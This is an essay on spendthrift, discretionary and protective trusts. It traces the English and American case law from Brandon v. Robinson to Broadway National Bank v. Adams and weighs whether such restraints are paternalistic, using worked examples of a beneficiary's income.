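# Spendthrift and discretionary trusts as precedents for protecting people from their own choices

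## How a trust can keep money out of its beneficiary's control

In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). Families use trusts to pass wealth from one generation to the next, and since at least the early nineteenth century some givers have also used them to protect beneficiaries from their own decisions. They mainly do this with two kinds of trust. A spendthrift trust bars the beneficiary from selling or pledging future payments, and bars the beneficiary's creditors from seizing them. A discretionary trust lets the trustee decide whether to pay anything at all. Both can bind adults of sound mind for decades, without anyone first having to show that they handle money badly.

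Every trust involves three roles. The settlor puts property into the trust, during life or by will, and sets its terms. The trustee, who may be a relative, a lawyer or a bank, holds and manages the property and must use it for the benefit of the beneficiary. Most of the American rules described here come from the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state-appointed lawyers, wrote for the states to enact.

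A trust splits ownership between the trustee, who has legal title, and the beneficiary, who gets the benefit. The shares and the bank account are in the trustee's name, and the trustee can sell or reinvest them. The split shows most clearly when a trustee goes bankrupt, because the trustee's own creditors get nothing from the trust property. *Creditor's Claims; Spendthrift and Discretionary Trusts* (2019), the code's article on creditors with its drafters' comments, calls this exemption the most significant feature of Anglo-American trust law compared with what civil-law countries offer. The beneficiary has only a claim on the fund through the trustee, on terms set by someone else, the settlor, who can try to make the claim impossible to sell or seize.

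Trust lawyers also divide trust property into principal and income. Principal is the fund, and income is what the fund earns, such as rent, interest or dividends. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* (2018) defines income as "current return from principal". The distinction matters because a settlor often gives the income to one person now and the principal to another later. Income that the trustee has paid out normally does not return to the trust, and the later beneficiary gets what remains.

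### Ana's income under a plain trust

Suppose Ana's mother leaves $1,000,000 to a bank as trustee. The bank must pay Ana the income, $40,000 a year, for 20 years, and then give the principal to Ana's children. Ana owes $200,000.

If the trust has no protective terms, Ana can sell her right to the income. A buyer who wants a 5% return would value the 20 payments at 40,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.05, or about $498,000. The payments add up to $800,000, so Ana would give up about $302,000 to have the money now. She could clear her debt and keep about $298,000, but she would receive nothing more from the trust for 20 years. She could instead sell only the next six payments, worth about $203,000, and start receiving income again in the seventh year.

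Her creditors do not have to wait for her to sell. Under the code, a court may order the bank to pay a creditor from Ana's present and future income, so the creditor does not have to return to court for each payment. Her income would pay off a $200,000 debt in five years, or in about six if the debt carries 5% interest. The court can limit the order to account for the circumstances of Ana and her family, and some states cap the creditor's share of each payment.

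The other forms change these outcomes in different ways:

| Form of trust | What Ana has | A buyer offering $498,000 | A creditor owed $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $40,000 a year, which she may sell | Gets the 20 payments | Can have a court attach the payments |
| Spendthrift | $40,000 a year, which she may not sell or pledge | Has no hold on the trust, at most a claim against Ana | Must normally wait until the money reaches Ana |
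| Discretionary | Whatever the trustee decides to pay, perhaps nothing | Finds no fixed payments to buy | Cannot normally force a payment |
| Support | What she needs for a stated purpose | Finds a right that depends on Ana's needs | Cannot normally force a payment |
| Protective (English) | $40,000 a year until an attempted sale, seizure or bankruptcy | Gets nothing, since the attempt ends Ana's right | Gets nothing from the trust, since seizure ends Ana's right |

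### What a spendthrift clause blocks

A spendthrift clause doesn't change Ana's $40,000 a year, but it limits what anyone can do with the money before she receives it. According to Hirsch (1995), in *Spendthrift Trusts and Public Policy*, if she sells her 20 years of income, the trustee will usually ignore the sale and keep paying her. The trustee may choose to pay the buyer instead, but Ana can cancel that arrangement for future payments at any time. Courts will not enforce the transfer, though many have let the buyer sue the beneficiary for breach of contract and collect from her other property. Ana's buyer would then be competing with her existing creditors, so no careful buyer would pay anything near $498,000. Ana can also refuse the gift at the start, because refusing property does not count as transferring it.

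The creditor owed $200,000 has to wait until each payment reaches Ana. It can then pursue the money like any other asset of hers, if it can find it. Hirsch describes a game of "hide-and-seek" in which the trustee, at the beneficiary's direction, pays each month into a different bank. The trustee cannot protect a payment indefinitely by withholding it. If the trustee was due to pay Ana on 1 January and still has not done so after a reasonable time, the creditor can take that payment from the trustee, which by then is in effect holding it as Ana's agent. *Creditor's Claims; Spendthrift and Discretionary Trusts* describes this rule as a compromise. If creditors could attach every payment on the day it fell due, the clause would protect almost nothing, and if trustees could hold payments back indefinitely, creditors would never collect. The clause also holds in a federal bankruptcy, although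 it does not stop a few kinds of creditor, such as a child owed support.

The trust imposes two restraints, which raise different moral questions. The voluntary restraint stops Ana from transferring her interest, and the involuntary restraint stops creditors from taking it. Preventing Ana from selling overrides her decision for the sake of her later self. Blocking her creditors may protect her from the results of earlier borrowing, but other people bear the loss. An argument that justifies one restraint may not justify the other, so Hirsch considers them separately, whereas most earlier writers treated them together.

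Restrictions on selling an interest and on creditors seizing it can also exist separately in practice. Some settlors have written "quasi-spendthrift" trusts, in which the beneficiary may sell their interest but creditors may not seize it, and some courts have upheld them. Some state lotteries have done roughly the reverse, paying prizes in instalments that the winner could not sell but that creditors in some states could reach.

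Each restraint can be evaded without the other. If Ana could not sell her 20 payments but her creditors could seize them, she would borrow against the payments, default, and let the lender collect them, which is much the same as selling them. If she could sell the payments but her creditors could not seize them, the creditors would press her to sell and repay them with the proceeds. The code avoids both problems by making a spendthrift provision valid only if it blocks both kinds of transfer, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 502* enacts that rule in nearly identical words.

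### Trusts in which the trustee decides

In a discretionary trust, Ana has no right to $40,000 or any other fixed sum. The trustee decides whether, when and how much to pay. The calculation that produced $498,000 cannot be used here, because a buyer would be paying for the chance that the trustee might someday decide to pay Ana. Under the code, her ordinary creditors cannot compel a discretionary payment, even if the trustee has abused that discretion and even if the trust contains no spendthrift clause. Ana herself may challenge an abuse in court, since the trustee's power to refuse has limits.

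With this protection, Ana can no longer plan around $40,000 a year, as she could under the spendthrift trust, and has to ask the trustee for money. The settlor gains a way to influence her spending, because the trustee can pay her landlord or hospital directly, or pay her less in a year when she is gambling. According to the Uniform Law Commission, trusts that leave all income and principal to the trustee's discretion have become more common, and even where the trustee must pay out the income, settlors often give the trustee discretion to pay out principal as well.

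A support trust sets a standard for the trustee, who must pay what Ana needs for a stated purpose, such as maintenance or education. If her reasonable living costs come to $30,000, she can claim $30,000, and the terms of the trust determine what happens to the other $10,000. Her right to payment is of little use to a buyer because the amount changes with her needs. American law used to treat creditors of a support trust differently from creditors of a discretionary one. The code drops that distinction, so neither group can force a payment. But Ana's own power to compel payment still depends on how much discretion the settlor gave the trustee and whether the terms include a standard.

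In practice the categories overlap, and a court may treat a trust as a spendthrift trust even if it has no spendthrift clause. In *Morrison v. Doyle*, a Minnesota case reprinted in a trusts textbook from CALI, an American publisher of law-school materials, a man had personally guaranteed business loans and defaulted. The lenders won a judgment of about $56,000 and tried to collect it from a trust that his wife had set up. Most of the trust's money had come from his mother. The lawyer who drew up her will said she had left his share to his wife to keep it from his creditors. The trust had no spendthrift clause but provided for payments for his "education, support, health, and maintenance". The state's highest court inferred from those words and from the family history that his wife had meant to create a spendthrift trust, and the lenders got nothing from it.

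Doyle was also the trustee, so he decided, within that standard, how much to pay himself. His trust worked very well against creditors, but it gave him little protection from his own choices because he applied the standard himself.

### The English protective trust

English courts do not enforce a bare ban on sale and seizure, but English settlors can achieve a similar result with a protective trust. The Trustee Act 1925, in *Part II General Powers of Trustees and Personal Representatives*, supplies standard terms for any income that a settlor places "on protective trusts". Under these terms, Ana would have a fixed right to her $40,000 until she did something, or something happened to her, that would deprive her of the right to receive any part of it. Selling the income or trying to sell it would end her fixed right. Bankruptcy would also end it, because the income would otherwise go to her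 creditors.

Her fixed right then ends. For the rest of the 20 years, the trustees hold the income on a discretionary trust for Ana, her spouse or civil partner, and her children and other descendants. The trustees may pay all of it to Ana, or spend all of it on her children and give her nothing. If she has no spouse, civil partner or descendants, the possible recipients are Ana and whoever would be entitled to the trust property or its income if she were dead.

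So Ana can lose her right to the income but cannot transfer it. A buyer who pays her $498,000 gets nothing from the trust, because her attempt to sell the right has already ended it. A creditor who tried to seize the income would also get nothing, but Ana would lose her guaranteed $40,000, so the creditor can use seizure as a threat. Hirsch compares the standoff to the game of "chicken", since the creditor threatens a move that would hurt both of them unless Ana finds the money elsewhere. She might well agree to hand over $10,000 a year to keep the other $30,000 secure. Under an American spendthrift clause, a creditor cannot threaten her this way, because an attempt to seize the income fails and Ana keeps her right.

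### Timing, spending and standard wording

A spendthrift clause controls when money arrives but not how the beneficiary spends it. Ana can put this year's $40,000 towards her rent or lose it at a casino on the day it arrives, and the clause gives the trustee no ground to withhold the next payment. The clause does limit the damage from a single decision. Ana could gamble away $498,000 in a night under the plain trust, but under the spendthrift trust she can lose one year's payment, along with anything else she owns or can borrow, and still receive the later payments.

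A spendthrift clause is weak protection against borrowing. In one exercise in the CALI textbook, a compulsive gambler named Ryan borrows $50,000 from a friend to pay off his gambling debts and promises to repay it from a spendthrift trust that his mother set up. Under the code, the friend cannot make the trustee pay. But the clause did not stop the gambling or the loan, and the friend who trusted Ryan's promise bears the loss. A settlor who mainly worries about spending needs a trustee with the power to refuse the beneficiary's requests for money.

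Many settlors who use the clause have no such worry. Lawyers typically add it as what Hirsch calls "boilerplate", and he quotes a handbook for estate planners that advises including it wherever the law allows. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws noted in its comments that spendthrift provisions "are often added to instruments with little thought". Under the code, a settlor can impose both restraints just by stating that the beneficiary's interest is subject to a "spendthrift trust", without giving a reason or offering evidence about the beneficiary. A conservator, by contrast, takes charge of an adult's property only if appointed by a court. When Hirsch wrote, New York and Tennessee applied both restraints to every trust unless its terms provided otherwise.

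## Whether a settlor may forbid the beneficiary to sell

The main legal defence of the spendthrift trust is that the settlor owned the property and was free to give the beneficiary nothing. Ana's mother could have spent her $1,000,000 or left it to a museum, and Ana would have had no legal complaint. According to this defence, she was therefore also free to give Ana something less than full control of the money, such as an income of $40,000 a year that Ana may not sell. By the same reasoning, Ana's creditors have no complaint either, because they could have read the will before lending to her and seen that they could not take the income.

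This argument doesn't depend on any facts about Ana. It applies equally to a gambler and a careful accountant, which helps explain why a settlor can impose both restraints without giving a reason. For the same reason, the argument, if sound, shows only that the mother was entitled to impose the restraint, not whether Ana is better off for it.

### Brandon v. Robinson

English law had refused to let a settlor forbid sale long before American judges worked out the argument for allowing it. In *Brandon v. Robinson* (1811), a will gave a man an income for life and barred him from selling or giving away future payments. He went bankrupt, and those collecting his property for his creditors claimed the income. Lord Eldon, who headed the court that enforced trusts, held that the bar had no effect. *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law* (Getzler, 2009), a history of how the two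 countries' rules diverged, quotes the central passage of his judgment. An owner may give property to a man until he becomes bankrupt, but if the gift is for life, "the donor cannot take away the incidents to a life estate". Incidents are the powers and liabilities that come with a kind of property, here the power to sell it and the risk of losing it to creditors.

Whether a settlor can restrict a sale therefore depends largely on the wording. Ana's mother may leave income "to Ana until she tries to sell it", the form used in protective trusts, because those words set when the gift ends. But she may not leave it "to Ana for 20 years, but she may not sell it", because that would give Ana the income for the full 20 years and then take away the right to sell that comes with it.

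The House of Lords had already taken a position similar to Eldon's in *Foley v. Burnell* in the 1780s, and English judges repeated the rule throughout the nineteenth century. Getzler connects the rule with a broader English preference for the beneficiary's control, which also produced *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), the case on ending a trust early.

### Nichols v. Eaton

The American break came in a case that could have been decided without one. Sarah Eaton, a wealthy widow, left property to three trustees, who were to pay the income to her four children in equal shares for life. If a son sold his share or went bankrupt, his right to the income would end, and the trustees would pay it to his wife and children or, if he had none, add it to the fund. But she also gave the trustees discretion to pay him any or all of the income he had lost.

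Her son Amasa failed in business. In 1867 he transferred all his property to Charles Nichols for the benefit of his creditors, and the next year he went through bankruptcy. He was unmarried and had no children. Nichols sued for the income, arguing that the trustees' discretion was a cover for paying Amasa exactly as before. Nichols had some grounds for suspicion, because Amasa was one of the three trustees and was said to have received $25,000 from the fund since his bankruptcy.

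The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Nichols in 1875. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that a bankrupt's creditors can take only what he could himself demand in court, and Mrs Eaton's will gave Amasa no right to demand anything. Amasa could not pay himself without the other trustees, and he could keep whatever they chose to give him. The will was therefore valid even under Eldon's rule.

Miller could have stopped there, but he went on to reject the English rule. He saw no reason why a life income must come with a power to sell it or liability for debts. If the rule had any basis, he wrote, it was the rights of creditors, and American states did not extend those rights as far. He believed that every state had exempted some property from seizure, from basic household implements to a professional's entire library or the family home. A lender who knows that the house is exempt loses nothing he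 had counted on. Because wills were public records in America, Miller thought the same was true of a lender to someone with a protected income.

He also cited state decisions that supported his view. In a Kentucky case, a will provided $25 a month to support Robert Pope. While Pope was away in the Rocky Mountains, $225 in unpaid instalments built up, and the court refused to let his creditors take it. Under the *Uniform Trust Code*'s rule on overdue payments, they probably could today.

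At the end of the opinion, Miller explained that he had set out these views to avoid seeming to accept the English rule, not because the Court found it "necessary to decide it". But he added that the judgment could rest on either ground. Lawyers generally class the passage as dictum, a remark by a judge that the decision did not depend on. Hirsch points out that counsel do not rigorously debate such remarks. Miller acknowledged that the lawyers defending the trust had hardly disputed the English rule, and that the Court had been too busy to look further into the state decisions.

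The passage was still very influential. Marquette University Law School's *The U.S. Supreme Court's Most Important Decision Affecting the Law of Trusts* (2010) describes how, over the next twenty years, more settlors used spendthrift clauses and more state courts upheld them.

### Broadway National Bank v. Adams

The highest court of Massachusetts considered the question in 1882. Charles Adams's brother had left $75,000 in trust, with the income payable to Charles twice a year for life, "free from the interference or control of his creditors" and with no power to assign it in advance. The trust had no forfeiture clause and gave the trustees no discretion over payment. A bank that Charles owed money asked the court for the income. Courts in Rhode Island and the Carolinas had followed Eldon, while courts in Pennsylvania, Vermont and Kentucky had not. After hearing the case argued twice, the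 Massachusetts court dismissed the bank's claim.

Chief Justice Morton's opinion in *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* contains the fullest early statement of the argument that a settlor may restrict a gift because the property is his. Charles Adams's brother owned the money absolutely and could give it outright or with any lawful restrictions. He gave Charles only a right to receive the income twice a year, and each payment became Charles's absolute property when it reached him. Creditors may take what a debtor owns, but they "cannot enlarge the gift" that someone else made to him.

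Morton also had to deal with an old common-law rule that an owner who transfers land outright cannot forbid the new owner to sell it. Sir Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century judge, had thought it absurd for a man with no prospect of getting the land back to restrain its new owner. Morton accepted the rule but denied that it applied to trusts. The trustee receives full ownership of the fund, including the power to sell it, and the beneficiary receives full ownership of each payment. He concluded that neither the fund nor the income is ever unsaleable.

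Morton then argued that the English position was inconsistent. English courts allowed a settlor to end the beneficiary's right on bankruptcy, or to leave payment to the trustees' discretion. If a spendthrift trust misled lenders by making the beneficiary look rich, he reasoned, these arrangements misled them just as much. He saw no reason why a settlor should have to do indirectly what the law would not let him do directly.

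### How far an owner's freedom to give extends

A person who is free to withhold a gift is not always free to give it on any terms he likes. Miller conceded this when he accepted the laws against tying up property for generations, and Morton when he accepted Coke's rule for outright transfers. The main critic of the new doctrine, the Harvard law professor John Chipman Gray, made Coke's rule an early step in his case. He wrote in *Restraints on the Alienation of Property*, first published in 1883, that a general condition against selling is void in an outright gift of land, a point he called "now past dispute". Ana's mother could have kept her house from Ana, but she could not have given it to her outright with a permanent ban on selling. A court therefore cannot decide which of her conditions to enforce just from her freedom to give nothing.

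The restraint also applies after the settlor has given the property away, and often after the settlor has died. For 20 years a bank and, if necessary, a court must disregard choices that Ana makes as a competent adult. Coke objected that the giver no longer had any stake in the matter, and Morton's answer does not fully meet that objection. The bank owns the fund, but it has no interest of its own in whether it pays $40,000 to Ana or to someone who has bought her right.

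Defenders can reply that striking out the ban would give Ana something her mother never offered her, an income she could sell at once for $498,000. If her mother had known that courts would do this, she might have chosen a discretionary trust or given the money to someone else. Ana can also refuse the gift if she dislikes its terms. This is a good reason to give the settlor's wishes weight, but it applies to every condition in every will, including those nobody thinks the courts should enforce. A court needs some further principle to decide which conditions are acceptable.

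### The dispute over giving and not giving

Gray replied, on legal grounds, that American judges had abandoned a settled principle. Before 1875, English and American courts had almost uniformly refused to enforce such bans, on life incomes under trusts as well as on outright gifts. According to Hirsch, Gray called Miller's doctrine a "startling novelty". In the preface to his second edition of 1895, part of which the bookseller Blackwell's reprints, Gray added that the Supreme Court had contradicted itself. Not long before *Nichols*, it had said that no one could restrict an interest so as to combine "right and enjoyment to the beneficiary" with immunity from creditors.

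The earlier statement calls those characteristics "inconsistent", which is the main point of the logical objection. A settlor cannot give something and also keep it. If Charles Adams has the income for life, it is his, and a man can sell what is his and must use it to pay his debts. If he can do neither, his brother has kept back part of what he claimed to be giving.

Morton answered that the brother had given Charles only a right to be paid twice a year. The power to sell future payments was never part of that right, so the brother did not have to take it away. On this description there is no contradiction, just as there is none in lending someone a car without permission to rent it out.

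Both descriptions fit the same $75,000 and the same payments. The two sides disagreed about whether a life income includes the power to sell it, and the gift contradicts itself only if it does. The English position was hard to defend on logic alone because, as Morton noted, Eldon's rule did not cover married women, whose trust income a settlor could make unsaleable. If forbidding a sale contradicted the gift, it would have done so for married women as well.

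Judges also had no agreed definition of ownership from which to deduce the answer. Getzler observes that English common law never produced a formal theory of ownership, and that judges worked out the rules on beneficiaries' debts piecemeal over centuries, as social conditions changed. The list of incidents that Eldon relied on recorded what earlier courts had been willing to enforce. Asking whether the power to sell is a *necessary* incident therefore amounts to asking whether courts ought to insist on it.

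For this reason later writers have mostly argued about policy. Hirsch, for example, treats the effects of spendthrift trusts on beneficiaries and creditors as a matter of public policy. Miller and Morton had already moved toward policy when they wrote that only the interests of creditors could justify the English rule. Even Gray, in another passage that Blackwell's reprints, claimed not to judge between the older scheme of law and morals and the one replacing it. Yet much of his preface is about the duty to pay debts, and he also attacked spendthrift trusts as paternalism.

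Policy arguments can separate questions that the logical dispute conflated. Getzler distinguishes two aims behind the nineteenth-century enthusiasm for free transfer: a working market in land and other assets, and a working market in credit. Morton's point about the trustee's power of sale addresses the first aim, because a bank can sell Ana's mother's shares on any business day. It doesn't address the second, because Ana still cannot borrow against her income.

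The distinction in Eldon's wording also matters for policy. Morton was right that either kind of trust may mislead lenders, but only the English beneficiary loses the fixed right in return for protection. How much that loss matters depends on the trustees. Amasa Eaton lost his right under a trust that met the English test, but apparently still collected $25,000.

### What creditors could have known

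The remaining premise is that nobody wrongs a creditor who could have learned the trust's terms. Even in the nineteenth century, it was doubtful that creditors could always learn them. Getzler questions whether settlors registered every trust made by will, and thinks it even less likely that they registered all the trusts they made during their lifetimes. A lender could have found Mrs Eaton's will in a public office, but not a deed that a settlor had signed and left in a trustee's files. Morton himself claimed only that "most deeds" were on record in Massachusetts.

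Miller's comparison with exempt property, which he wrote "seems perfect", is also weaker than he thought. A legislature decides which property to exempt and can limit its value or repeal the exemption, whereas a settlor creates a private exemption and chooses both its size and who benefits. Exempting a workman's tools may be good policy, but that doesn't show that a family should be able to put an income of any size beyond the reach of creditors. Some creditors also never decided to lend. If Ana injures a pedestrian by careless driving, the pedestrian would have had no reason to look up Ana's mother's will before the accident.

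Even if every creditor had read the will, the premise would justify only the involuntary restraint, not the voluntary one. If a buyer has studied the terms, accepts the risk and offers Ana $498,000, neither of them needs protection from being misled. The only remaining justification for letting the bank ignore their bargain is her mother's wishes.

### How the American rule arose

The doctrine had haphazard beginnings in America, so its acceptance by the courts is weaker evidence of its wisdom than if they had adopted it after careful debate. When New York revised its property law in 1828, the revisers set out to simplify trusts and strengthen creditors' position. They kept a narrow exception for trusts supporting vulnerable relatives such as women, children and the infirm, who would receive income they could not sell. According to Getzler, a further revision in 1830 opened these trusts to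 beneficiaries of every kind. Hirsch reports that the revisers' own notes show they wanted only very limited restraints, and that careless amendment and later misreading produced the opposite. Erwin Griswold, whose *Spendthrift Trusts* was the standard treatise, attributed the result to "pure oversight or accident". Many other states then copied versions of the statute.

There is another reason the New York law fits badly with the argument that settlors may restrict a gift because the property is theirs. Hirsch notes that the law at one time made beneficiaries' interests unsaleable whatever the settlor wanted. A mother could not use such a trust to give her daughter a saleable income, so the mother's freedom to dispose of her money cannot justify that rule.

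Pennsylvania reached a similar position without intending to. In England, trusts were enforced by separate courts of equity, which had developed ways for creditors to reach a beneficiary's interest. Early Pennsylvania had no court of equity. Its ordinary courts saw the trustee as the owner and had no procedure for taking the beneficiary's share, so the beneficiary was protected. Miller cited six Pennsylvania cases in *Nichols*, apparently without realising how unusual the state's courts had been. Soon after his opinion, several influential treatises happened to be published or revised, whose writers included it to stay current, and later courts cited the treatises. Griswold speculated that without these coincidences spendthrift trusts might never have won general acceptance in America.

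This evidence explains how the doctrine started better than why it succeeded. Dozens of courts and legislatures did not keep the rule for a century by oversight. The Pennsylvania opinions that Miller quoted gave substantive reasons, including that lenders ought to find out what they are lending against. The Massachusetts judges knew the English rule and had heard it argued twice when they rejected it in 1882. In 1895 Gray conceded, in words that Marquette University Law School quotes, that "State after State" had accepted the new doctrine. The Supreme Court endorsed Miller's remarks in *Shelton v. King* in 1913, and by 1995 Hirsch could list only New Hampshire and North Carolina as still refusing to enforce spendthrift trusts.

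Social historians have tried to explain the rule's purpose. Lawrence Friedman, in *The Dynastic Trust* (1964), tied it to wealthy families' need to keep fortunes together for generations, and Getzler describes Friedman's study as stressing tax and investment pressures as well as protection from insolvency. Gregory Alexander, in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century* (1985), looked for an explanation in legal thought. Nineteenth-century lawyers believed both that owners should be free to dispose of property and that property should circulate freely. These beliefs conflicted when a trust included a restraint, because the giver's freedom limited the recipient's, and American courts increasingly sided with the giver.

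Getzler offers two overlapping hypotheses, drawing on both accidental and social causes. The first is that Americans who had grown rich in open markets wanted to protect their families' money from those markets. Credit was volatile, and by some estimates a man could expect to become insolvent at least once in his life, so failure could look like bad luck rather than bad character. The second is that American lawyers wrote into law what English families had long achieved by custom. English landowners kept estates together by persuading each new heir to tie up the land again for the next generation, and they relied largely on family pressure and expensive lawyers to do so. Americans had neither the same customs nor the same class of lawyers, and they preferred explicit rules. On this view, the two countries differed more in how openly they indulged dynastic ambition than in how far they indulged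 it.

The second hypothesis explains why England could do without the spendthrift clause, but not why American states disagreed with one another. Getzler suggests that Massachusetts judges were close to the state's rich families, and that regions with less old wealth may have been more hostile to the clause, but he says nobody has yet done the state-by-state research needed to test this. The choice among these accounts matters fairly little for the moral question, because in none of them did judges or legislators establish that beneficiaries did better under restraint.

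### Property the protected person already owns

The argument from the settlor's property applies only when one person gives property to another. Morton's court left open, as "a different question", whether a man could put his own money in trust for himself, free from sale and from his creditors. A property treatise excerpted in Chest of Books' *The homestead exemption Part 13* treats it as agreed that an owner cannot shield his own interest from his creditors in this way, even in states that accept spendthrift trusts, and suggests that he might well be equally unable to bar himself from selling it. No American state allowed such trusts when Hirsch wrote, but some have since allowed them.

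A stranger who restrains an owner has even weaker grounds. Suppose Ana had earned the $1,000,000 herself, and a bank or a government took control of it for her own good and paid her $40,000 a year. The money would not be a gift, and the owner's right to set terms, which her mother could invoke, would belong to Ana alone. Anyone defending the restraint would have to show something about her, such as that she could not manage the money or had agreed to the arrangement.

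Sometimes it is unclear who owned the money first. When a careless driver's insurer settles an injury claim by paying into a spendthrift trust for the victim, the insurer provides the money, as a settlor would, but it does so to satisfy a claim the victim already had against the driver. Hirsch found that courts had not conclusively decided whether to treat such a trust as one the victim had made. Virginia's legislature had recently resolved the question there by letting creditors and buyers reach any trust funded with a legal claim.

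## Whether the protection wrongs or harms the person protected

Even if Ana's mother had the right to forbid Ana to sell her income, she may have wronged Ana by overriding a decision that was properly Ana's, or harmed her by leaving her worse off than an outright gift would have. These complaints need different answers, because a restraint can wrong Ana while saving her from ruin, or cost her money even though she gladly accepted it.

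### What makes an act paternalistic

Critics have long called these trusts paternalistic, often without defining the word. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, one person acts paternalistically towards another if three conditions hold:

- The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
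- The other person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

Philosophers have criticised all three conditions, but, as Van Oosterum observes, people who argue about public policy still rely on them.

The first condition makes the definition hard to apply to a trust. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's best interests. Because the child had no legal claim to the inheritance, Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty or, on most views of autonomy, with the child's autonomy. Ana had no claim to her mother's $1,000,000 either, so by the same reasoning her mother did not act paternalistically when she left her an income instead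 of the capital, however little she trusted Ana.

Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, has a wider account that avoids this result. She defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs to decide, because one thinks one's own judgement is better. Paternalism in this sense need not take away anyone's liberty, and a refusal to help can be paternalistic too. For example, if Ana asks her mother for $10,000 that her mother doesn't owe her, a refusal is not paternalistic if her mother refuses because she needs the money herself, but it is if she refuses because she thinks she knows better than Ana how Ana should live.

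LSE's *Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to a case in which Tina takes over part of Ursula's decision about where to study. Ursula may accept that Tina knows more about education and still resent the interference, because knowing more does not entitle Tina to direct Ursula's life. Ana could likewise resent her mother's interference even if her mother were an excellent investor.

Other definitions fall between these two. The one in *Internal and External Paternalism* counts omissions, and it covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as their actions. According to the same work, Dworkin wrote only of interference with "liberty of action" in an early paper.

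Other people also act later to enforce the trust. Years after the gift, Ana finds a buyer at $498,000, but the bank ignores the sale and the courts support the bank. This looks more like interference than the gift did, although anyone who agrees with Chief Justice Morton that Ana never received a power to sell will deny that she has lost one. But the bank and the court may not meet Dworkin's third condition. A federal court explained in 1994, in a passage Hirsch quotes, that Pennsylvania enforces spendthrift clauses to protect the donor's property right and "not out of any concern for the beneficiary". On Dworkin's definition, that court was not acting paternalistically, even if the settlor was.

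Settlors' motives vary too. Hirsch notes that some may value thrift for its own sake and others may simply enjoy control. Some may be protecting the rest of the family. A child who knows that soft-hearted parents will rescue him has a reason to overspend, since each rescue brings him money that would otherwise go to his more careful siblings. A clause that removes this temptation partly serves the siblings. If a lawyer adds the clause to every trust as standard wording, the settlor may have had no view of the beneficiary. None of these cases fits Dworkin's third condition neatly, but the clause restrains Ana just as much in each. Showing that a trust is not paternalistic therefore doesn't show that it does her no harm.

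Cornell (2015) argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person cannot make good judgements for herself. He rejects the view that coercion makes paternalism objectionable, since a more coercive measure can be less objectionable. His account would explain why it matters which children in a family have their trusts restricted. Ana learns little about her mother's opinion of her from a clause that appears in all the children's trusts, but if the clause appears only in Ana's, everyone at the reading of the will learns what her mother thought of her.

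### Three heirs under the same clause

The debate over when paternalism is justified is largely about how voluntary a choice is. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back anyway. Joel Feinberg is the best-known defender of the soft view. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg opposed using the criminal law to save people from their own sufficiently voluntary choices.

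Suppose three siblings, Ben, Clara and David, are each due $40,000 a year for 20 years, subject to the same spendthrift clause, and each wants to sell the right to those payments.

Ben is careless. He has found a buyer at $300,000 and has never worked out that the payments are worth about $498,000. Hirsch recalls that English courts used to set aside such "catching bargains" routinely. A soft paternalist can halt the sale while somebody shows Ben the arithmetic. But if Ben then says he would rather have a few lavish years than a steady income, the soft paternalist has to let him sell at the better price, whereas the spendthrift clause still prevents the sale.

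How to judge Ben then depends on another of Dworkin's distinctions, between weak paternalists, who interfere only with a person's means, and strong paternalists, who also interfere with their ends. If Ben wants a secure old age and wrongly believes he can sell now and still have one, he is mistaken about means. If he cares more about next summer than about being seventy, only a strong paternalist would overrule him. A settlor can rarely know which will be true of her son in fifteen years, and Ben may not be sure himself.

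Clara is addicted to gambling and would sell her interest in the trust at almost any price. Her choice may not be fully voluntary, so even soft paternalism supports restraining her as long as the addiction governs her decisions. But the clause fits her badly, because she can still lose each year's $40,000 in an evening, and if she recovers in the fifth year, she remains bound for another fifteen.

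David is prudent. He has a fair offer of $498,000 and wants to use the money to buy into a medical practice that will earn him more than the trust does. Soft paternalism gives no ground for stopping him. Neither does hard paternalism, because a hard paternalist must still believe that the restraint makes David better off, and it makes him worse off. The clause can bind David only as a by-product of a rule made for people like Ben and Clara.

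Dworkin describes a further defence, based on what people would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. People who know that they undervalue the future might all accept a law requiring seat belts. The siblings might likewise accept some restraint on their inheritances before they knew which of them would turn out careless. They seem more likely to agree to a waiting period or a five-year restraint than to twenty years without an exit. David would give up a great deal for a risk that mostly falls on others, and Clara would want a way out once she was well.

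### Gray's charge that the trusts coddle adults

Gray attacked spendthrift trusts on moral as well as legal grounds. In passages that Hirsch quotes, he complained that they abandon "individual liberty" for the sake of the community's weaker members. He wrote that it was not the law's job to join a "futile effort to save the foolish and the vicious" from what they had brought on themselves. He considered paternalism the essence of both spendthrift trusts and socialism. In his preface, he also feared that the fashionable "amiable altruistic sentiment" of his time would fail against the facts of nature.

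Gray's complaint combines a claim about liberty with a claim about character. Hirsch replies to the first that Gray considered only half the question. If a court strikes out the clause, Ana gains freedom, but her mother loses the freedom to dispose of her property as she likes. Because one of them must lose some freedom either way, Hirsch concludes that an argument from liberty alone cannot settle the question.

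Gray could accept that someone must lose and still say that the losses are unequal. Ana loses control over her own finances for 20 years, while her mother loses control over another adult's finances, often after her own death. In *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, Hirsch and Wang (1992) describe some thinkers who hold that the dead deserve no deference and others who think that a right to consume property implies a right to control it forever. Hirsch and Wang argue that lawmakers should ask how a dead owner controls property, as well as for how long. Hirsch later applied this point to spendthrift trusts. A settlor who decides which grandchild receives the fund does not reduce its total value to the family, but one who forbids sale makes the gift worth less to the recipient.

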